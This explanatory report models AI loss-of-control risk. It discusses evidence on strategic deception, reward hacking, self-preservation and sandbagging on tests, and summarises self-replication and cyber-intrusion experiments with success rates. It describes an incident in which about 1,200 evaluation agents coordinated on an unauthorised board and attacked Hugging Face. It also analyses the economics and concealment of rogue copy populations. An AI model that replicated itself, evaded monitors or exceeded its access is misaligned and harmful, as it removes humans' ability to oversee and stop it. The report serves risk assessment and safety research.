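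Tests of these tendencies can still provide evidence about skill, as GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits did in METR's tests. An analyst can estimate propensity from how often a model looks for flaws and capability from how often it succeeds.

Capability may also change propensity. The Safety Report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. A risk model should therefore raise the chance of an attempt as capability grows, but keep that tendency out of the capability term.

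### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence for their eight properties using 19 studies. Some of the studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. For each, three of the authors independently judged three kinds of validity, and the majority decided:

- Construct validity asks whether the test measures the property it claims to measure.
- Content validity asks whether it covers all the important aspects of that property.
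- External validity asks whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The team graded each kind of validity as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". Even one "insufficient" made the finding speculative. Otherwise, the finding was weakly plausible or implausible if most grades were "caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable", depending on the direction of the result. The team then combined the findings for each property.

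| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |

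The overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", summarises how good the evidence is and which way it points. It is not a probability, so an analyst should not translate it into a low number. A very dangerous system would receive the same verdict as a fairly harmless one if researchers had tested both only in artificial settings. Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm it was meant to measure.

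The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues found that stricter scoring would make agency, persuasion and all three tendencies speculative, while more generous scoring would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Their choice of studies was probably somewhat biased toward positive results, since they prioritized influential work and striking positive results attract more attention than null results. Even so, no property was rated highly plausible.

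Situational awareness was the only property whose verdict reversed when the scoring changed. The study with the strongest methods of the 19 found little of it. The studies that did find it could not rule out that models had memorised public tests. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments.

The conflict is partly about definitions. The Safety Report defines the ability by what a system does, whereas Uuk and colleagues also considered whether it has real knowledge of itself. The capability term depends on whether the system can tell when it is safe to act. A system that recognises a test from memory can still behave well during that test. But memory will probably not help it much to recognise a monitoring system that its developer built last month, so memorised tests are poor evidence of whether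 it can recognise new monitoring.

### Where to count skill at avoiding oversight

Huang and colleagues gave monitoring evasion its own factor, while the Safety Report lists oversight evasion among the capabilities. Either choice can work, because evasion affects success and an analyst can split the chance of success into cases. Given an attempt,

P(success) = P(unnoticed) × P(success | unnoticed) + P(noticed) × P(success | noticed)

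Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of going unnoticed, and that it succeeds 50% of the time if unnoticed and 2% of the time if noticed. Its total chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 16.4%. If better monitoring reduces the chance of going unnoticed to 10%, the total falls to 6.8%, and the analyst has to revise only one estimate.

A separate factor for evasion is more convenient when developers change their monitors more often than their models. Counting evasion in both places, however, understates the risk. An analyst who used 16.4% as the capability term and then multiplied it by the 30% chance of going unnoticed would get 4.9%, less than a third of the right answer.

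Evasion can't have a fixed score, since the same model may fool one monitor and not another. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 applied this reasoning to control-undermining capabilities in general. Better oversight raises the minimum capability needed to defeat it, so an old estimate of a dangerous skill level could become too pessimistic even if the model hasn't changed.

Skill at avoiding oversight also affects how accurately every other skill can be measured. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. No matter where in the risk model the analyst counts evasion, they need to allow for the possibility that a model held back on tests of its other skills.

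### A test for inclusion

An analyst can decide whether a candidate belongs in the capability term by asking three questions about it:

1. Is it necessary on at least one pathway?
2. Would raising it alone raise the chance of success?
3. Could the system obtain it from people, tools or other AI systems?

A skill is necessary on a pathway if every attempt by that pathway fails without it. Which skills are necessary depends heavily on the pathway. A system that has to leave its developer's computers must be able to get itself running somewhere else, but a rogue deployment hidden on those computers doesn't need to, which may be one reason researchers disagree about self-replication. Necessary skills are most useful for ruling out danger, because a system that clearly lacks one and cannot get it from another source cannot succeed by that pathway, however good it is at everything else.

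The second question is how much the estimate would change if one skill improved while the other skills, affordances and safeguards stayed the same. Some necessary skills fail this test. Almost every software-based pathway requires a system to type commands into a computer, but leading models already do that well enough that further improvement would change the estimate very little. Other skills are helpful but not necessary. A system might get a password by breaking into a server or by persuading an employee to reveal it, and improving either skill would raise the chance that at least one method works.

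A skill may also add nothing for now because some other step always fails first. Better persuasion is useless to a system that staff shut down before it can contact anyone. The analyst should keep such a skill on the list and check it again when the earlier obstacle goes away.

The second question is difficult to answer by experiment because developers rarely improve one skill without improving others. An evaluator could get a rough answer by having a human expert perform one step for the agent and seeing how much further the agent gets. If the agent then completes the task, the missing skill was the obstacle, but if it soon fails at another step, improving the first skill alone would have achieved little.

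The third question matters because a system can sometimes succeed without having a skill itself. In the reading group's *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one commenter suggests that a system with extraordinary powers of social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. A low score on AI research would then offer little protection. The relevant measure is the best performance the system can achieve, by itself or through others.

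Sotala (2018) gives several reasons why someone might set an AI system free, including profit, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, and desperation in the face of death. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that people could deliberately release highly agentic systems. In those cases the system would not need skill at breaking out, although it might still need other skills to stay outside human control afterwards.

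Outside help does increase the risk of exposure, because a person the system recruits may report it and a purchase leaves a record. If a skill is available only through other people, the analyst should therefore give it less weight to reflect that added risk. A tool already installed on the system's computer needs little or no such reduction.

Cyber intrusion and persuasion pass the test because each could open a route that is otherwise closed. Self-replication passes for pathways in which the system leaves the developer's machines. AI research passes indirectly, because it could improve the other skills. Theory of mind probably does not need its own entry, because it helps an attempt mainly by making persuasion and deception more effective, and tests of those two skills already reflect it. Economic productivity is harder to decide, because money can buy computing power, but a system good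 at hacking might steal both.

### The objection that power comes from the environment

Some critics think lists of skills are the wrong place to start. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system's power depends on its environment more than on its skill.

Stix and colleagues compare a system that only transcribes archived military documents with one that helps select targets. The military uses both, but a failure in the second could do far more damage, even if the underlying model is the same. Sotala describes a system that has great power without any formal access. It officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The system's competence helped create that position, but its power comes from how the employees behave.

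The objection does not justify leaving skill out, because skill and access increase each other's effects. Suppose two systems differ only in skill and have the following chances of success with narrow and broad access. The figures are illustrative.

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled system | 0.1% | 5% |
| More skilled system | 0.2% | 40% |

The difference in skill hardly matters with narrow access, as the critics would expect, but it raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points with broad access. Someone who studied only systems with narrow access could easily conclude that skill is unimportant, and then badly underestimate the effect of giving the more skilled system broad access.

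Access is also likely to grow with skill. Stix and colleagues accept that their proposed restrictions make systems less useful, and that the incentive to relax them will grow as systems become more capable. They also think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant wider permissions, or find a way around the limits. If access a depends on capability c, and safeguards stay fixed, the full effect of a small increase in capability on the chance of success f is

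df/dc = ∂f/∂c + (∂f/∂a) × (da/dc)

The first part is the direct effect of skill, holding access constant. The second is the effect of the extra access that comes with greater skill.

An estimate for a future system should therefore not assume that it will have the same access as today's systems. In the example above, an analyst who expected the more skilled system to keep narrow access would put its chance of success at 0.2%. If its developer gave it broad access because it was so good at its job, its chance would actually be 40%.

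## Self-replication

Self-replication means that a system runs copies of itself on computers its developer does not control. This is another way a system can gain access that nobody granted it. For a language model, a full copy includes the weights and the harness, the software through which the model uses tools. Evaluators usually separate four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, getting the copy to run on the new machine, and keeping it running.

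Some definitions also include a tendency to replicate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without being explicitly prompted. AISI had no evidence of models doing this spontaneously, and its published success rates measure only whether models can do the necessary tasks. The capability term should include those rates but not the tendency to replicate.

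*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that mostly measures propensity. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically scales it down, and the researchers check whether the agent replicates in response. A model that never replicated in this test might still be very good at copying itself on request.

### Tests of the whole process

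The newest results come from Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they argue that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them.

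The researchers also tested the full cycle on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tested, whose weights anyone can download, only GLM-5.2 completed the cycle (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

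Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right about self-replication and hacking, at least for the eight-machine test. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it directed the process from a separate server. The devices also had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The test is still useful evidence about installation, one of the four abilities.

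An earlier experiment came closer to meeting the definition. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety group Palisade Research instructed agents to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers had built a single weakness into each server.

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Got a working copy running |
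|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is the right choice for the capability term, because a model that refuses has not attempted the task. The exclusion makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs.

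The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. If a leading model escaped this way, the copies would be Qwen models, and an analyst would have to base any later step of the pathway on Qwen's capabilities.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained control of the server in every run and Qwen3.6-27B in 58%, but Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies about twice as often. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller model to copy and used a different harness. Still, using intrusion skill alone as the capability term would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for replication.

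Air and colleagues also showed that copies can make further copies. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all three targets and told the agents where to find them.

Real targets would be harder to attack. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence, and that real web applications rarely expose login details as theirs did. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* and points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The results are therefore good evidence that models can do the technical work of copying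 themselves, but weak evidence that they could do it against a competent defender.

### Why high scores on the parts can mislead

Until 2026, most of the evidence came from tests of separate components of self-replication. The best known is RepliBench, which Black and colleagues released in April 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new computers, and persisting there. Some tasks involve buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

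Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score was pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7% of them would score above 50%.

AISI later reported that, across 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access.

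A model that scores 60% on the component tasks of self-replication can have a much lower chance of replicating, because it must succeed at every step. If replication took four independent steps and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same effect in the Palisade experiment. In all 37 runs that it did not refuse, it took control of the server and found the model's files. It copied the weights in 32 runs, started the software to run them in 26, and got a working copy in 6. Its success rate averaged 86% across the eight steps, counting only the runs that reached each step, but it completed the whole task in 16% of the 37 runs.

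The overall success rate was low mostly because of the last step, so it could rise quickly. Three months after Opus 4.5, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which raised the success rate from 23% to 85% on the last step and from 16% to 81% on the whole task. An analyst who had treated the 16% as a stable margin of safety would have had very little warning of the increase.

Some of the weak steps may be fixable without a better model. When the open-weight agents failed during copying, it was usually because file transfers were slow or the model filled its context window. Air and colleagues think a better harness could help with both the break-in and the copying.

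A low success rate also offers little protection if the system can keep trying. In a longer chain of copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of runs at the third machine. Ten independent attempts at that rate would give a 46% chance of at least one success, if nobody notices the failures and intervenes.

*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, uses five tasks to give each model a single score for its ability to self-replicate. The score is convenient for tracking progress, but evaluators can't tell from it which step a model fails or how close the model is to succeeding at that step. They should report the success rate for the whole process and for each step.

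### What copies add to a risk model

Self-replication raises the chance of success in two ways. The first is that it makes a system harder to shut down. Suppose that copies are running in n places, and that defenders independently overlook each one with probability q. The chance that at least one copy survives is

P(survival) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If defenders miss 1% of copies, a single copy has a 1% chance of surviving, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies survives. That copy can then replicate again. This calculation overstates the advantage of numbers if the copies are similar, because a method that finds one will probably find most of the others. In the Palisade experiment, agents set up their copies in varied ways, which would make it harder to find one method that detects most of them.

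The second effect is a larger workforce, as in Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of human-level systems. How much work the copies can do depends on their hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, and The Dispute Index gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second. At that rate, writing a million tokens would take about 30 days.

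Running many copies could partly make up for the slowness. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines that included more than 1.8 million Android devices. If all these devices were as powerful as the test boxes, they could run 120,000 copies of the model. As with Karnofsky's copies, having so many would help mainly with work they can divide among themselves.

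Neither effect is enough to overcome human opposition. A million copies running on television boxes would not control a power station or an army, and people could keep them out of important systems without finding every copy. The copies would still need other skills, such as intrusion or persuasion, to turn their numbers into influence.

The weight self-replication deserves therefore depends on what counts as success. Replication accounts for most of the capability term if success means a population of agents that nobody can shut down. Cybernews quotes the Anthropic researchers as advising people to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay", which would arguably be a loss of control over those agents. If success means overcoming people who actively resist, replication is only one input, and the estimate may be low even for an agent that scores high on it.

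### The rogue replication threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is the best-known account of the danger. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. To last, a population of such agents would have to earn enough to pay for hardware or steal the hardware, avoid detection, and replace copies faster than people remove them. Recent prices and test results roughly indicate how hard each of these would be.

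**Earning.** Air and colleagues estimate that hardware for the smaller Qwen models rents for $1–2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn about $24–48 a day to pay for itself. To grow, it also has to support a new copy until that copy can earn. If a copy earns e dollars a day, rent is k dollars a day, and a new copy needs s days of support, the time it takes to save for one is

T = k × s / (e − k)

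If a copy pays $36 a day in rent and must also cover ten days of its successor's rent, it can fund a successor in 10 days by earning $72 a day, or in 90 days by earning $40 a day. Honest work might not be very profitable, because anyone can download the same open-weight model and sell its labour for little more than the rent. Fraud could pay better, but victims and banks would have reason to investigate. Stolen hardware costs no rent, but its owners may notice that it is in use.

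**Hiding.** If each copy makes b new copies a day and lasts L days on average, it leaves b × L successors. The population grows only if this number is above one, so the average copy has to last more than about 1.44 times the population's doubling time with no removals. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator population on household devices to double within days. If doubling took three days, the average copy would have to survive for a little over four.

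Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took in their experiment with the 10 days companies typically take to detect an intrusion. On those figures, a population of copies could grow very quickly. But the 10-day figure is a median for intrusions in general, and given O'Reilly's point about large file transfers, defenders could notice a model copying itself much sooner. By contrast, hardly anyone monitors household devices, but they run models very slowly.

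To spread, copies also need machines to run on. Air and colleagues say that few servers on the open internet have suitable processors. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable, a step they did not test. Smaller models could run on more machines, so the results on cheap devices matter even though the copies would be slow.

Critics such as Kurtzer and O'Reilly mostly dispute how far the experiments carry over to the real world. There is also disagreement about how much priority replication should get. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI likewise moved replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can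 be released. These changes show the companies no longer use replication alone to decide on safeguards, but they are not evidence that models are bad at it.

It is also unclear how general competence relates to the threat. The LessWrong forum post *algorithmic perfection* attributes to METR the view that rogue replication requires a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours. Even if that threshold is right, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall above or below it depending on how METR scores cheating. A direct test of replication would be more informative.

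### Which pathways require it

Self-replication is close to necessary on pathways that begin with escape, because a single shutdown would end an attempt that relied on one copy. Improving this skill alone would raise the chance of success when installation or persistence is the step that fails, but not when the model cannot obtain its weights.

People can supply some of the skills that self-replication requires. Anyone can download an open-weight model and install it, so the model does not have to steal its weights or find its first machine. Air and colleagues discuss criminals or governments that might deliberately release self-replicating agents. A low score on obtaining weights is reassuring for a closed model with good security, but it is almost no reassurance for an open one.

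Other pathways do not require copying to outside machines. The forum post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. Even in those that do, the agents might only need to start and hide extra copies of themselves inside the company that built them, as in the cases METR assessed.

A system can cause harm without a rogue deployment, through the work people have given it. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* argues that sabotage is an important danger from systems well beyond current models but short of superintelligence. For example, a model can secretly weaken safety research while doing its usual work in the company. An analyst should leave self-replication out of the capability term for these pathways, since a model that failed every replication test could still succeed.

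## Cyber intrusion

Cyber intrusion means gaining access to computers or data without the owner's permission. It could help on more pathways than self-replication. A system skilled at intrusion might take its own weights from its developer's servers, hijack machines to run on, steal money to pay for more, and keep hidden access after someone tries to remove it. It might also break into the software that monitors it, which would help even a system that never leaves its developer's computers.

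These uses explain why hacking appears on lists as different as Bostrom's and the one in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Lists that omit it tend to include skills that partly depend on it. Self-replication may require access to someone else's server, for example, and evading oversight may require access to the monitoring records.

Much of the measurement of cyber capability comes from people worried about misuse. AISI's Trends Report treats cyber skill and loss of control as separate areas. AISI's simulated attacks end once the model controls the network, but a system escaping human control would then have to keep that network while its owner tried to take it back.

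### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks much as METR does for software. It uses short exercises in which a model finds and exploits a weakness in a self-contained system, and its main figures are for an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

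In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, close to METR's trend for software, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 each year. Some of this revision may come from the choice of period, since the data in the Trends Report go back to early 2023. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

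These horizons are now close to the limit of what the exercises can measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

The limit makes models easier to compare, but it understates what they can do with more computing power. This matters for loss of control because a system that had hijacked enough machines could decide for itself how much computing power to use.

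### Simulated company networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to a small, weakly defended network and tries to take it over completely. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial system. In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy.

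| Model | Range | Results published | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None |
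| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be equally good at The Last Ones, although only the newer one completed Cooling Tower.

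The average number of steps completed can also understate an important difference between models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole 32-step attack, although its first version completed only moderately more steps on average than Claude Opus 4.6 (22 compared with 16).

A failure can be misleading too. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

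### The Zero Energy results

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. According to the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route by itself. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

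Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Another GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

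GPT-5.6 Sol's failure makes the change look very sudden. METR tested Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A capability term based on Sol's score would have been badly out of date within about three months.

However, the conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, as it notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had turned off some standard Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

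The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and, unusually, did not use cloud services. It had no real users or old equipment, either of which could have given the models more ways in. The NCSC thinks it may have been more secure than many real company networks.

AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is compatible with the caveats. The results probably understate the models' skill, since a larger budget or better supporting software could improve it, but they probably overstate the chance of success against a similar network with a security team watching it.

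### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards its models need. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cyber skill. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

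Outside tests support the increase but suggest a limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security lab Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's claim could still be correct, since "well-protected" may be a lower standard than "fully hardened", but the difference matters a great deal if the target is an AI developer's model weights.

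Some high scores may also depend on models remembering known vulnerabilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark but 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Memory is a less plausible explanation for the Zero Energy results, because nobody had planted a route for the models to recognise.

A Critical designation cannot serve as a probability of success, because it also changes the safeguards. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's complete activity and reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. A more skilled model could therefore have a lower chance of success inside OpenAI than a less skilled model had under the old safeguards. An analyst who updates the capability term after such a designation should update the safeguards too.

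### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents used these skills against a real company. During an OpenAI cyber evaluation, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

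The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible. The attack is stronger evidence that cyber skill can carry over to real systems than any result from a cyber range, because Hugging Face's network was not a test environment.

However, METR judged that the agents' actions were mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and the incident was not a bid for lasting power. The agents did not face a long effort to remove them, so the incident gives little information about whether they could have survived one.

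It is also unclear how much of the success came from individual skill. Hundreds of agents could search in parallel and share what they found, whereas most cyber scores describe one agent working alone. If the attack needed that many agents, an individual score would understate what the group could do, but one agent might have been enough, in which case the others mattered less than their number suggests. Repeating the attack in a simulation with different numbers of agents would help settle this.

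The figure of 700 out of 1,200 should not go into the capability term because it measures how many agents took part, not how often they succeeded. An analyst also cannot calculate a success rate from the incident without knowing how many similar attempts failed.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. By contrast, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the internet was off in the Zero Energy tests. The internet connection, an affordance, made AISI's test of skill a risk to outsiders.

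### Skill relative to defence

A cyber score can be converted into a probability of success only for a particular target and defender. An AI developer's weight storage, a hospital and a neglected home router differ enormously in how hard they are to break into. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

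Speed is one reason an active defender matters. Suppose an attack takes T hours, defenders are equally likely to stop it in any hour, and M is the median time they need. The chance that the attack finishes before they stop it is

P(finished in time) = 2^(−T/M)

The table applies this to the median Zero Energy runs. The defenders are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the attack would otherwise succeed.

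| Median time defenders need to stop an attack | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 88% | 96% |
| 1 day | 29% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 0.06% | 7% |

Both models solved the range in every completed run, so their scores are identical. They would also do about equally well against slow defenders, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be roughly a hundred times as likely to succeed against the fastest defenders in the table. Results from a range without defenders don't show this difference unless evaluators also report how long each attack took.

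The real difference could be larger or smaller. AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms in The Last Ones, so they had no reason to avoid detection. If avoiding detection would slow a model down, its recorded time is too short. But a model might also find a route that sets off fewer alarms if alarms had consequences.

An attacker is more likely to succeed if many targets would serve its purpose. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of breaking into any one organisation. That is its chance of success if it needs a specific target, such as the organisation whose server holds its weights. If any of 500 organisations would do and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is about 92%. The same intrusion skill is therefore more likely to be enough on a pathway that needs only some computing power than on one that needs a particular company's secrets.

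Defenders can also use AI. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) reports that the British government is exploring similar uses across its departments. If attack and defence improve equally, a rising cyber score does not necessarily mean that an intrusion is more likely to succeed.

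Equal improvement is far from guaranteed, because finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they can't maintain them properly. Many organisations will probably be slower, so well-run companies could become safer while neglected machines become easier targets.

Defenders with access to the best closed models may have a head start over attackers using open-weight ones. AISI's Trends Report cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. That would give defenders some time to fix flaws before an escaped open-weight model could find them. The head start would not help if the best closed model escaped, because defenders would have nothing more capable to use against it.

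### Whether intrusion alone is enough

Cyber intrusion belongs in the capability term for pathways that require access the model hasn't been granted. It is close to necessary for a closed model that has to take its own weights from a secure developer, unless an employee helps or the deployment already gives the model access to them. It matters less for an open-weight model, or for one that sabotages research it has been assigned.

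A system could also buy access to a network from criminals who have already broken into it, or use another model that is better at hacking. A low cyber score is therefore most reassuring when the system has no money and no way to contact anyone outside.

Where intrusion is necessary, its importance depends on what happens afterwards. The chance of success is then

P(success) = P(gets in) × P(keeps control | gets in)

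Suppose a system has a 10% chance of breaking in and, once inside, a 2% chance of turning that access into lasting control. Its overall chance of gaining lasting control is 0.2%. Perfect intrusion skill would raise this only to 2%, assuming that it did not also help the system keep control.

Cyber skill would also help a system keep control by letting it hide its access or regain it. As with self-replication, whether intrusion is enough depends on what counts as success. Criminals already keep large networks of hijacked devices running, so intrusion could be nearly enough to create a population of agents that nobody can shut down, if the system can also install working copies of itself.

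Intrusion is much less likely to be enough if people actively resist the system. Owners can disconnect a hijacked computer, erase it and restore its data from a backup. A system with access to a power company's network might cause a blackout, but it would still depend on people to repair the equipment and supply its electricity. To stop them from cutting it off, it would need to hide for a long time, make them depend on it, or persuade or threaten them. METR's assessment of company agents found them much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at technical work, so high cyber skill alone would probably get such a system through only the first steps.

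Faster attacks could also contribute to passive loss of control. If attackers can complete an intrusion in a few hours, companies have a strong reason to let AI systems detect and block attacks without waiting for staff. Those systems would need broad authority over the network, and employees might eventually be unable to check the systems' decisions. An analyst who counted only the attackers' skill would miss this transfer of authority to AI systems.

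## Persuasion and manipulation

A system that has broken into a network can still lose access if people disconnect the machines, so it may need some of those people to cooperate. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The capability term covers both, because permission is equally useful to the system whether it came from an honest argument or a lie.

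Recent experiments show that AI systems can change opinions in text conversations more effectively than expert humans. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a system could get a wary employee to help it escape.

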